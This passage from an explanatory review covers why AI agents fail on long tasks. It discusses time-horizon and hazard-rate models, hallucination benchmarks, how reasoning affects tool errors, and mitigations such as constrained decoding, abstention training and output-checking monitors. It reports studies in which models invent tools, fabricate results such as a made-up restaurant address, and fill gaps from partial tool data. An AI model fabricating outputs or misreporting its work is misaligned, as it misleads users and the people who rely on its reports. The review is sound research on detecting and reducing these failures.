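Self-conditioning matters only after an agent's first error. It can't explain why flawless runs are rare, because the probability of a flawless run depends only on how the model behaves before it has made any mistakes. Suppose an agent makes its first error at step 10 of 50. If its error rate stays at 2 per cent, it will make 0.8 further errors on average in the remaining 40 steps, but if the rate rises to 10 per cent, it will make four. In the invoice task, that could mean five customers get the wrong email instead of one or two.

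### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If $t$ is the length of the task and $T$ is the time horizon,

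$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent time horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50 per cent success and 15 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one can ruin the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

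The second part of that inference is weak because both compounding formulas, with and without repairs, produce an exponential decline. An agent that makes many errors and repairs nearly all of them can have the same curve as one that makes few errors and repairs none.

Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, $k$:

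$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

The hazard rate is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same time horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
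|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the time horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones. A falling hazard rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as in the earlier example where clustering raised success from 36 to 56 per cent. METR's data can't easily separate these explanations, because they give success rates on different tasks but not the point at which the agent went wrong.

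### What longer time horizons imply

Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

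Under the constant-rate model, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the rate of unrepaired errors, $e(1-c)$. A 27-fold increase in the horizon therefore means that this rate has fallen by a factor of about 27, from roughly 1.2 per cent per minute of human work to 0.04 per cent. At the current pace, it would fall tenfold in a year. These figures are rough, because the model is an approximation and METR has changed its tasks. But they rule out any version of the drift argument in which a fixed error rate puts long tasks permanently out of reach.

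Success rates alone can't show whether $e$ fell or $c$ rose. Agents could have made a twenty-seventh as many errors, or made a third as many and cut the share they left unrepaired to a ninth of what it was. Suppose an agent takes one step per minute on a 27-hour task, or 1,620 steps. If it errs on 2 per cent of them, it makes about 32 errors, and it has to repair about 98 per cent of its errors to succeed half the time. If it repairs none, it can err on no more than about 0.04 per cent of steps to succeed as often.

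A high $c$ is plausible in software work, because an agent can run its code and see whether it fails. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Feedback may explain much of this gap, but developers can also train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers, which would lower $e$ as well. Either way, a 27-hour time horizon is weak evidence about an agent that emails customers, which gets less feedback on its mistakes.

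The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

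The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks is therefore a much bigger advance than going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also counts against a constant chance of failure per minute, which would make AI much more likely to fail at a 30-minute task than at a two-minute one.

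At its time horizon, an agent fails half the time, which is far too often for many jobs. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of up to 23 minutes. With $k$ at 0.6, the limit would be less than a minute and a half. A third curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long as his. Ord concludes that nobody knows the length of task that agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability.

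### What share of failures these errors explain

The compounding formulas treat all errors alike, whether the cause is a hallucination, a fallacy, a lost connection or a vague instruction. How much hallucinations and fallacies matter depends on the share of failures they cause, which is much harder to establish than how often they occur.

Hallucinations can occur in nearly every run. In *LexAgentHallu*, even the best combination of model and software, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a standard agent loop, had at least one hallucination in 89 per cent of its runs. *LexAgentHallu* selected many of its questions for difficulty, keeping a closed question only if six other models failed it on all four attempts. Some runs reached the right answer despite faulty reasoning, so the presence of a hallucination doesn't prove that it caused a failure.

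*AgentHallu* uses a stricter test based on cause. Its researchers collected 693 trajectories, with an average of 7.6 steps, and classed 443 of them as hallucinated. For these they looked for the step responsible. Let $y(\tau)$ be the answer at the end of trajectory $\tau$, $y^*$ the correct answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ the trajectory that results from correcting step $t$ and letting the agent continue from there. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

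$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^* \text{ and } y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^*\,\}$$

This works well when a single error causes the failure, but less well when there are two independent errors. Suppose the invoice agent searches with the wrong date range and also leaves out a customer when it copies the results. If correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, the final list is still wrong, so neither step meets the definition.

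Even when a single step causes a failure, models are poor at finding it. The most accurate of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right step 41.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for random guessing. For tool-use errors, the five commercial models averaged 11.6 per cent. GPT-5 improved from 32.7 to 42.7 per cent when it received the trajectory one step at a time, but used more than three times as many tokens. Across three models, average accuracy fell from 29.9 per cent on trajectories with up to five steps to 11.4 per cent on those with eleven or more. Human annotators also found the task difficult, initially agreeing on the step in 77.9 per cent of cases. Sorting thousands of failures by cause automatically would therefore be unreliable, at least with these 2025 models.

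The 443 cases also can't show what share of failures comes from hallucination. The benchmark counts any plausible but wrong final answer as a hallucination, so every failure in it is a hallucination by definition. The researchers also excluded runs that ended without an answer, removed cases on which four AI judges agreed, and balanced the categories. In 73 cases, the error began with an incorrect message from the user, which many people wouldn't call a hallucination by the agent.

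Studies of failed runs give mixed answers. METR's 2023 report mentions repetitive loops more often than hallucination. Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed runs and estimated that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In some of these failures, the agent noticed that something had gone wrong but blamed the wrong cause, which is a false-cause fallacy. In others, it kept repeating an unsuccessful action, so the estimates are an uncertain measure of either hallucination or fallacy. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, nearly all the failures of the newest models involved an agent that did not recover from an obstacle, but this doesn't identify the original error.

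*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) attributes most failures in multi-agent systems to poor specification and poor coordination. This is evidence against treating hallucination as the main cause, though the categories overlap. If a company asks for "last month's invoices" and the agent guesses wrong about which ones it means, one researcher could blame the vague instruction and another the agent's unsupported assumption, since either a clearer instruction or a question from the agent would have prevented the failure.

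## What step-by-step reasoning does to tool errors

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer or call a tool. Writing these steps could help an agent catch an error, or lead it to a plausible excuse for making one. For example, an agent that has no email tool might work out that it can't send the reminders and tell the user so, or it might reason that a company with customers must have an email tool and call one that doesn't exist. Experiments support both possibilities, depending on the type of error and how the researchers varied the reasoning.

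### When the right tool is missing

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving a model's reasoning makes it invent tools. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two tests of 296 requests each, and in both the model should point out that it lacks the necessary tool. In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools at all. When a user asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with an address tool, it claimed to have done so and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the distractor test, the model has one tool, which can't do the job. When a driver asked for a different route because of roadworks, the same model called a tool that calibrates the car's sensors, on the grounds that this would make navigation more accurate.

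The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on tasks that required reasoning and tool calls, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. As the model got better at the tasks, it also hallucinated more in both tests. Hallucination rose again when the researchers repeated the experiment with school mathematics problems that involved no tools, so the increase can't come only from practice at calling tools.

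Another experiment compared training with and without a reasoning step, using the same tool tasks, reward and settings. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages.

| Qwen2.5 7B | No tool | Distractor | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

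Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. They also checked whether training had made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent.

The model that reasoned also learned far more in training, which complicates the comparison. Its reward rose by 0.23, against 0.06 for the other model. Every training task could be solved with the tools provided, so a model that learned the tasks well also learned that giving up is never rewarded. The mathematics problems always had an answer too. The increase in tool errors may therefore come partly from successful training on solvable tasks, as Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing would predict. Comparing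 the two models at the same reward would help separate this effect from that of reasoning itself.

The no-tool rate also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. When a user told the trained model to call a money-transfer function, it wrote a line of code to call it, which counted as a hallucination. The user had implied that the function existed, and in a real agent the call would simply fail. An invented restaurant address is more serious because it produces no error message.

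Yin and colleagues then compared existing models with and without reasoning. Qwen3 8B and 32B have a setting that switches reasoning on and off. The other rows compare an ordinary model with a separate reasoning version.

| Model | No tool, ordinary (%) | No tool, reasoning (%) | Distractor, ordinary (%) | Distractor, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
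| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

Reasoning was associated with more hallucination in every pair, and this consistency is stronger evidence than most of the individual gaps. Each test had 296 requests, so the rise from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B amounts to four replies, and chance could easily produce the 4-point rise in Qwen3 32B on the distractor test. The 21-point rise in Qwen3 8B on the same test is much too large to be chance. However, the instructions on that test were different for reasoning models, which were told to think first and then call functions, and this may explain part of the gap.

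All of these models are open. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but the training experiments used only the 7B model. Each test covers a single step, so the model has no chance to recover after an error message.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for the same two situations in small Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, the models made fewer calls that they should not have made, but also skipped more of the calls they should have made. Ke and colleagues count only actual tool calls as errors, whereas Yin and colleagues also count replies that answer without the tool or claim that it exists. Reasoning could therefore reduce needless calls while increasing invented answers.

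The error rate depends heavily on the test set-up. With reasoning off, Qwen3 8B called the irrelevant tool in 1.1 per cent of Ke and colleagues' distractor trials but hallucinated in 36.2 per cent of Yin and colleagues'. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent would make this mistake in actual use.

### What changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's internal activity. They gave Qwen2.5 7B the same inputs before and after its mathematics training and compared each layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

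$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The matrix $K$ records how similar the original model's activity is for each pair of inputs, and $L$ does the same for the trained model. HSIC measures how strongly two such matrices are related. A CKA of 1 means training left the pattern of similarities unchanged, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

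CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the tool requests. Training on mathematics had therefore changed how the model processed tool requests more than how it processed mathematics. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on abstention, treats this "representation collapse" as the mechanism behind the extra hallucinations.

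That goes further than the evidence. CKA shows that something changed, not that the change caused the hallucinations, and Yin and colleagues say they have no complete causal account. Their results for the model trained on tool tasks also count against a simple version of the idea. In that model, CKA in the early layers fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88, with similar drops for tool requests and mathematics, yet the training produced hallucination rates of 90 and 100 per cent.

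A second analysis used a simple classifier to distinguish correct replies from hallucinated ones by the model's internal activity. The classifier was most accurate in the later layers, at just over 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that the difference becomes visible there, but the signal is weak.

Ke and colleagues' detectors provide better evidence on when a model decides to make a needless call. In Qwen3 4B with reasoning on, a detector applied to the model's activity before the reasoning began had an average precision of 0.08, where 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, it reached 0.68. The model therefore seems to decide while it reasons, rather than deciding first and then writing a justification.

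### When a tool returns a bad result

Reasoning looks more helpful in two of the three studies that planted faults in tools. Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without written reasoning, so that agents went straight to the next action. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent of runs, with increases for every model and every type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, fabrication rose from 38 to 52 per cent.

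The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6 per cent with reasoning and 45.5 without), so the extra fabrications without reasoning replaced honest failures. Reasoning helped these agents stop when they couldn't find the right answer, an ability it seemed to damage in *The Reasoning Trap*. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that writing about a result gives an agent a chance to notice that the result is incomplete, but they measured only the outcomes and not how often this happened.

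Yang and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each version adopted plausible but wrong results from each tool.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary | 81.9 | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 63.1 | 32.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, ordinary | 75.7 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 57.7 | 35.5 | 19.2 |

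The reasoning versions may reject more wrong results because they are better at the tasks even without tools. This is quite likely in arithmetic, where the reasoning version of the 30B model solved 88 per cent of the problems unaided and the ordinary version solved 66 per cent. Better unaided accuracy can't explain much of the drop in web search, where the two versions answered 44 and 42 per cent of the questions correctly without the tool. On search questions that each version could answer unaided, the reasoning version gave up its correct answer 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.2 per cent for the ordinary version.

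Step-by-step reasoning did not help in every case. When a sub-agent's summary contradicted the models' existing knowledge, the reasoning versions adopted the false claim slightly more often than the ordinary ones. When the code executor's result was wrong by a factor of more than two, the reasoning version of the 30B model adopted it 30.9 per cent of the time and the ordinary version 26.8 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance.

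Kraishan found a less favourable pattern in three pairs of models, matched by task and fault. The table shows the reasoning model's rate minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points. "Changed plan" means the agent's next action differed from the failed one, and "recovered" means the task ended in the same state as in a fault-free run.

| Model family | Noticed the fault | Changed plan | Recovered |
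|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The overall differences in noticing and replanning are too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recovery could be. Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps agents think of another action more than it helps them check a result. Qwen3 accounts for much of the effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

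Kraishan's measure of noticing may also disadvantage reasoning models, because it counted only problems that the agent mentioned. A reasoning model might deal with a problem in its private reasoning and then act without mentioning it, which would make it look less observant and more willing to change its plan. But it should then recover more often, and it did not.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples of reasoning causing an agent to make mistakes before it has any result to check. In one, the agent worked through a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never called the code tool, which it had used correctly with reasoning off. In another, the agent started with a strong belief about part of the question and searched for confirmation, while the version without reasoning asked a neutral question and found the answer at once. In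 a third, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. These examples don't show how often reasoning hurts, but they show that it can lead to too few tool calls as well as too many.

### What could explain the conflict

Three differences between the studies might explain their results. These explanations are inferences from comparing separate experiments, none of which was designed to test them.

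Training a model to reason may make it readier to act, while reasoning before a particular action gives it a chance to catch mistakes. The largest increases in *The Reasoning Trap* came from training, and turning on reasoning in a finished model usually made much less difference. Kaynar and colleagues changed only whether agents wrote out their reasoning, and three of their four models were not reasoning models. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on questions beyond their knowledge, also fits this explanation. Reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, but letting a reasoning model think for longer did not raise its hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did better on the medium reasoning setting than on the low one.

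The explanation does not easily account for Qwen3 8B, whose distractor rate rose by 21 points when reasoning was switched on, or for the reasoning versions of Qwen3 that resisted Yang and colleagues' bad search results. A direct test would be to take the model that Yin and colleagues trained to reason and make it act without reasoning. It should still invent tools if the training is the cause, but do so less often if the reasoning is.

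The kind of fault may matter as well. A wrong total or a half-empty table gives an agent something to check against its own calculation or the rest of the task, whereas a missing tool requires it to notice an absence and then decide to stop. *HalluWorld* found a similar contrast in questions that did not involve tools. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent on questions it could answer by reading the text carefully, but raised it from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent on questions about what would happen next. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent the intermediate steps. But with reasoning, Ke and colleagues found fewer needless calls when the tool was missing, and Kraishan found that agents noticed bad results less often, so the kind of fault can't be the whole explanation either.

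Model size explains part of the pattern. In the no-tool test, reasoning raised the error rate by 26 points in Qwen3 4B but by only 2 to 7 points in the three largest models. In the distractor test, the increase was about 8 points in Qwen3 4B and 6 to 9 in the largest models. Larger models may easily detect that they have no tools but still use a tool that doesn't fit the task.

### Tests on newer models

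Tests on 2026 models suggest that extra reasoning makes little difference to whether an agent refrains from unnecessary action. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents had to recognise that a reported bug did not exist and leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8 per cent at the highest, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable, not just told to think harder.

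*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar result for judging sources. Three Claude models and a Qwen model gave little weight to sources with spurious methods, but sources with spurious numbers influenced them about as much as sound ones did. This weakness was present before the models began to reason, and turning reasoning on did not correct it. Ke and colleagues, by contrast, found that needless tool calls form during reasoning, so when an error arises may depend on the kind of error.

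None of these experiments switches reasoning on and off in a leading model while withholding a tool it needs. The closest evidence comes from AgentAbstain, in which Liu and colleagues removed necessary tools but did not vary the reasoning. They scored each model on missing-tool tasks whose solvable version it had completed. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, abstained properly on 48 per cent of these tasks. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did so on 86 per cent, but its successor GPT-5.1 did so on only 46 per cent. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 tasks, and the models differ in much more than their reasoning. Still, GPT-5's result, and the perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same kind of task, show that a model can reason well and still abstain properly when it lacks a tool.

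## Ways to prevent and catch these errors

Reasoning before acting reduces some tool errors and increases others, so developers can't rely on it alone. They can also restrict what an agent writes in a tool call, train it to report when a tool is missing, check its answer against what its tools returned, and have a person approve risky actions. These measures apply at different points in the agent's loop, and each misses errors that another might catch.

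### Restricting tool calls

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes constrained decoding, which stops a model from naming a tool that doesn't exist. A model writes a call one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Before each pick, a checker sets the probability of every token that couldn't continue a valid call to zero. If a company's only tools are "search_invoices" and "send_email", the model can't write "list_overdue_customers". Constrained decoding also prevents missing brackets and misspelt argument names.

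A call in a valid format may still be wrong. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested constrained decoding on two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Without reasoning first, the smaller model picked the wrong function 24.5 per cent of the time and the larger 9.5 per cent. After a little reasoning, both always picked the right function, but only about 63 per cent of their calls were correct because they got the arguments wrong. Constrained decoding can't fix this because, as *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows, a format that permits several values doesn't indicate which one the user wants. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding didn't improve the correctness of calls by Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote them in a valid format.

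Constrained decoding can also lead a model to call a tool when it should decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could meet and 200 that none could. Under constrained decoding, the models could write only a listed name or "None". In English, the smallest model's correct tool choices rose from 26.0 to 43.0 per cent, but its correct abstentions fell from 65.0 to 35.5 per cent. Across the six combinations of model and language, abstention clearly worsened in four and clearly improved in none.

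This can happen even though "None" is allowed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 60 per cent chance of starting a sentence such as "I don't have a tool for that", a 25 per cent chance of naming a tool and a 15 per cent chance of writing "None". Constrained decoding rules out the sentence and scales up the other two, so the chance of a tool call rises to 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the amount of probability removed predicted the damage only when it exceeded about 48 per cent.

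Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the agent lacks a suitable tool. If $x$ is the share of such requests, the restriction changes the smallest model's overall accuracy in English by

$$17.0(1-x) - 29.5x$$

percentage points, which is a gain until $x$ reaches about 37 per cent. If a mistake on these requests does three times as much harm as a mistake on the others, the limit is about 16 per cent. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off. The restriction raised one model's tool selection from 49.5 to 78.1 per cent on one benchmark, but lowered another's score for declining from 83.6 to 60.9 per cent on a different one. Both studies used small models, and the largest of Lee's lost much less than the smallest.

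Software can also check argument values against the company's records before it runs a call. In Chethan's simulated factory, a lookup in the list of stations would have rejected "BOND-1". Without that check, the search returned an empty result, which the agent took as good news. Lookups work well against invented values. If a company has 2,000 customers and five-digit customer numbers, a number made up at random has about a 2 per cent chance of belonging to a customer. But a number copied from the wrong row of a customer list will always pass. Requiring the customer's name and number to match would catch that mistake, unless the agent took both from the wrong row.

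### Teaching models to abstain

When no tool fits the request, the model has to recognise this and tell the user. Yin and colleagues tried two ways of getting their reasoning-trained Qwen2.5 7B to do so. The first was to add the instruction "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. In some pairs the tool was missing, and the better reply said so while the worse one made up a tool and its output. In other pairs, meant to stop the model from becoming passive, the tool was available, and the better reply used it while the worse one refused.

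| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, distractor (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After reasoning training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The instruction barely helped, perhaps partly because it doesn't tell the model what to do instead. In the distractor test, it doesn't forbid the mistake, because the irrelevant tool is one the researchers provided.

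Preference training helped much more, but the model lost about half of the reward it had gained from reasoning training and still hallucinated more than it had originally. This was one training recipe on one 7B model, so it can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to admit failure, and Claude Opus 4.7 are far more capable, yet both usually abstained in AgentAbstain when a tool was missing. However, Opus 4.7 completed fewer solvable tasks when prompted to look for reasons to refuse, so caution can still make a model less useful.

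### Detecting a bad call from inside the model

A detector can also try to recognise a bad call from the model's internal activity before the tool runs. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activity in a model's last layer as the model wrote the tool's name, the arguments and the end of the call. If the estimated probability of a hallucination exceeds a threshold, the software can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. The detector adds almost no computation because it uses activity that the model already produces.

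The researchers report that their detector had an accuracy of 86 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B, 73 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 74 per cent for a 7B Qwen model. Only 17 per cent of the Qwen model's calls were hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 83 per cent of the time. The researchers' detector caught 62 per cent of the Qwen model's hallucinated calls, but only 34 per cent of its flags were correct. Out of 2,000 calls, it would flag about 600, of which about 400 would not be hallucinated, and miss about 130 hallucinated calls. For GPT-OSS 20B, 86 per cent of the flags were correct, but the detector missed 47 per cent of the hallucinated calls.

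Healy and colleagues compared the internal detector with a simpler method that asks the model for the same call three times and flags disagreement. The simpler method was correct about 94 per cent of the time and almost never raised a false alarm, but it takes several times as much computation. They report that the internal detector caught more hallucinations on all three models, but the figures they use for it are averages over good and bad calls. It actually caught more only on Qwen. Repeated asking misses errors that the model makes every time. Qi and colleagues found that models often have a habitual choice of tool, so three identical calls could all be wrong.

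Neither method can tell that a well-chosen search will return out-of-date invoices. That error appears only after the call.

### Prompts and labels for tool results

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions for handling wrong tool results. "Compare" told the agent to identify the claim or value its answer depends on and compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the task. "Verify" told it to run one different check if there was any conflict, such as a new query or another calculation method. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain its choice. The table shows the average adoption rate for six models, with their accuracy when tool results were correct in brackets, both as percentages.

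| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 (94.2) | 39.0 (68.1) | 40.2 (99.8) |
| Compare | 67.6 (90.9) | 29.3 (63.7) | 31.2 (100.0) |
| Verify | 70.0 (94.2) | 35.2 (69.9) | 30.4 (99.9) |
| Disclose | 72.0 (93.3) | 38.0 (66.4) | 38.6 (99.9) |

The researchers recommend the "verify" instruction because "compare" lowered accuracy on two of the tools when they returned correct results. On web search, however, nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. None of the other five models lost as much as one point. Qwen3 30B also received corrupted search results in far fewer runs, so the instruction may have led it to answer from memory instead of searching.

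"Compare" worked best when the model already knew something about the subject. It cut the adoption of false claims about nineteenth-century novels from 33 to 11 per cent, but for papers published after the models' training, the rate fell only from 58 to 54 per cent. "Verify" may do better in practice than in this test. The code executor corrupted the output of every program, including one written as a check, and the sub-agent returned the same false summary when asked again. An independent source would have given the agent a better chance of catching the errors.

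Kraishan found that a similar instruction, which told agents to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, did not help them notice faults. The detection rate changed by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5 points for its reasoning version, both small enough to be due to chance. For quiet faults, the rate went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kraishan didn't tell the agent what to compare the result with or what to do about a mismatch. Kraishan's instruction also applied to every call in a long task, while Yang and colleagues' agents had one question to answer. Kraishan uses this second difference to explain why Sun and colleagues had earlier found that a short warning helped models judge a single output.

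The studies also measured different outcomes, since Kraishan counted whether the agent wrote that something was wrong, and Yang and colleagues counted whether the wrong value reached the final answer. An agent that silently corrects a number would count as a success only in the second study. Kraishan's test was also small. It had about 93 quiet faults with the instruction and a similar number without it, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 points if the trials are independent. It could easily have missed an improvement as large as the 4 to 10 points that "compare" and "verify" achieved. Even in Yang and colleagues' study, neither instruction clearly changed how often Gemma 4 31B adopted wrong search results or wrong arithmetic, so a null result in a single model family is unsurprising.

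Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent of runs, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell from 15 to 6 per cent when the system refused access to a file, but did not fall when a tool returned partial data (38 per cent without the instruction and 40 with it). An agent that treats a partial table as complete has not detected any missing data to report.

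Tool providers could label how reliable their results are. When Yang and colleagues labelled wrong search results as "low" reliability and told agents to consider the label, average adoption of these results fell only from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent. With the label "high", it was 74.9 per cent. Labels had no significant effect when agents were not told to consider them. Providers would also need to know which results are unreliable.

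Changing the model itself did little better. Preference training on examples of resisting wrong search results lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points in three open models. A simple classifier could identify almost perfectly, from a model's internal activity, whether a code result the model had accepted was correct or corrupted. The researchers tried to use this finding by adding a signal that pushed the activity towards the pattern for corrupted results. At a low strength, this cut Qwen3 30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 per cent and raised its accuracy from 23 to 29 per cent. At the highest strength, its accuracy when given correct results fell from 100 to 10 per cent. The other two models gained little or no accuracy at any positive strength.

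### Checking the answer against the record

Software can compare the final answer with the agent's trajectory before the user sees it. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a second model whether each answer was fabricated. This worked badly. Of the second model's 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and only 46 rejected wrong ones. The team then built a monitor that does most of the checking in code.

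Suppose an agent has to add up a company's revenue and reports 48,750 dollars. The monitor checks the answer as follows.

1. It extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none, it asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, it recalculates the figure from the rows that the tools returned, and rejects the answer if the two differ. This has to come before the search for matching values, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
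3. For other answers, it looks for the values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

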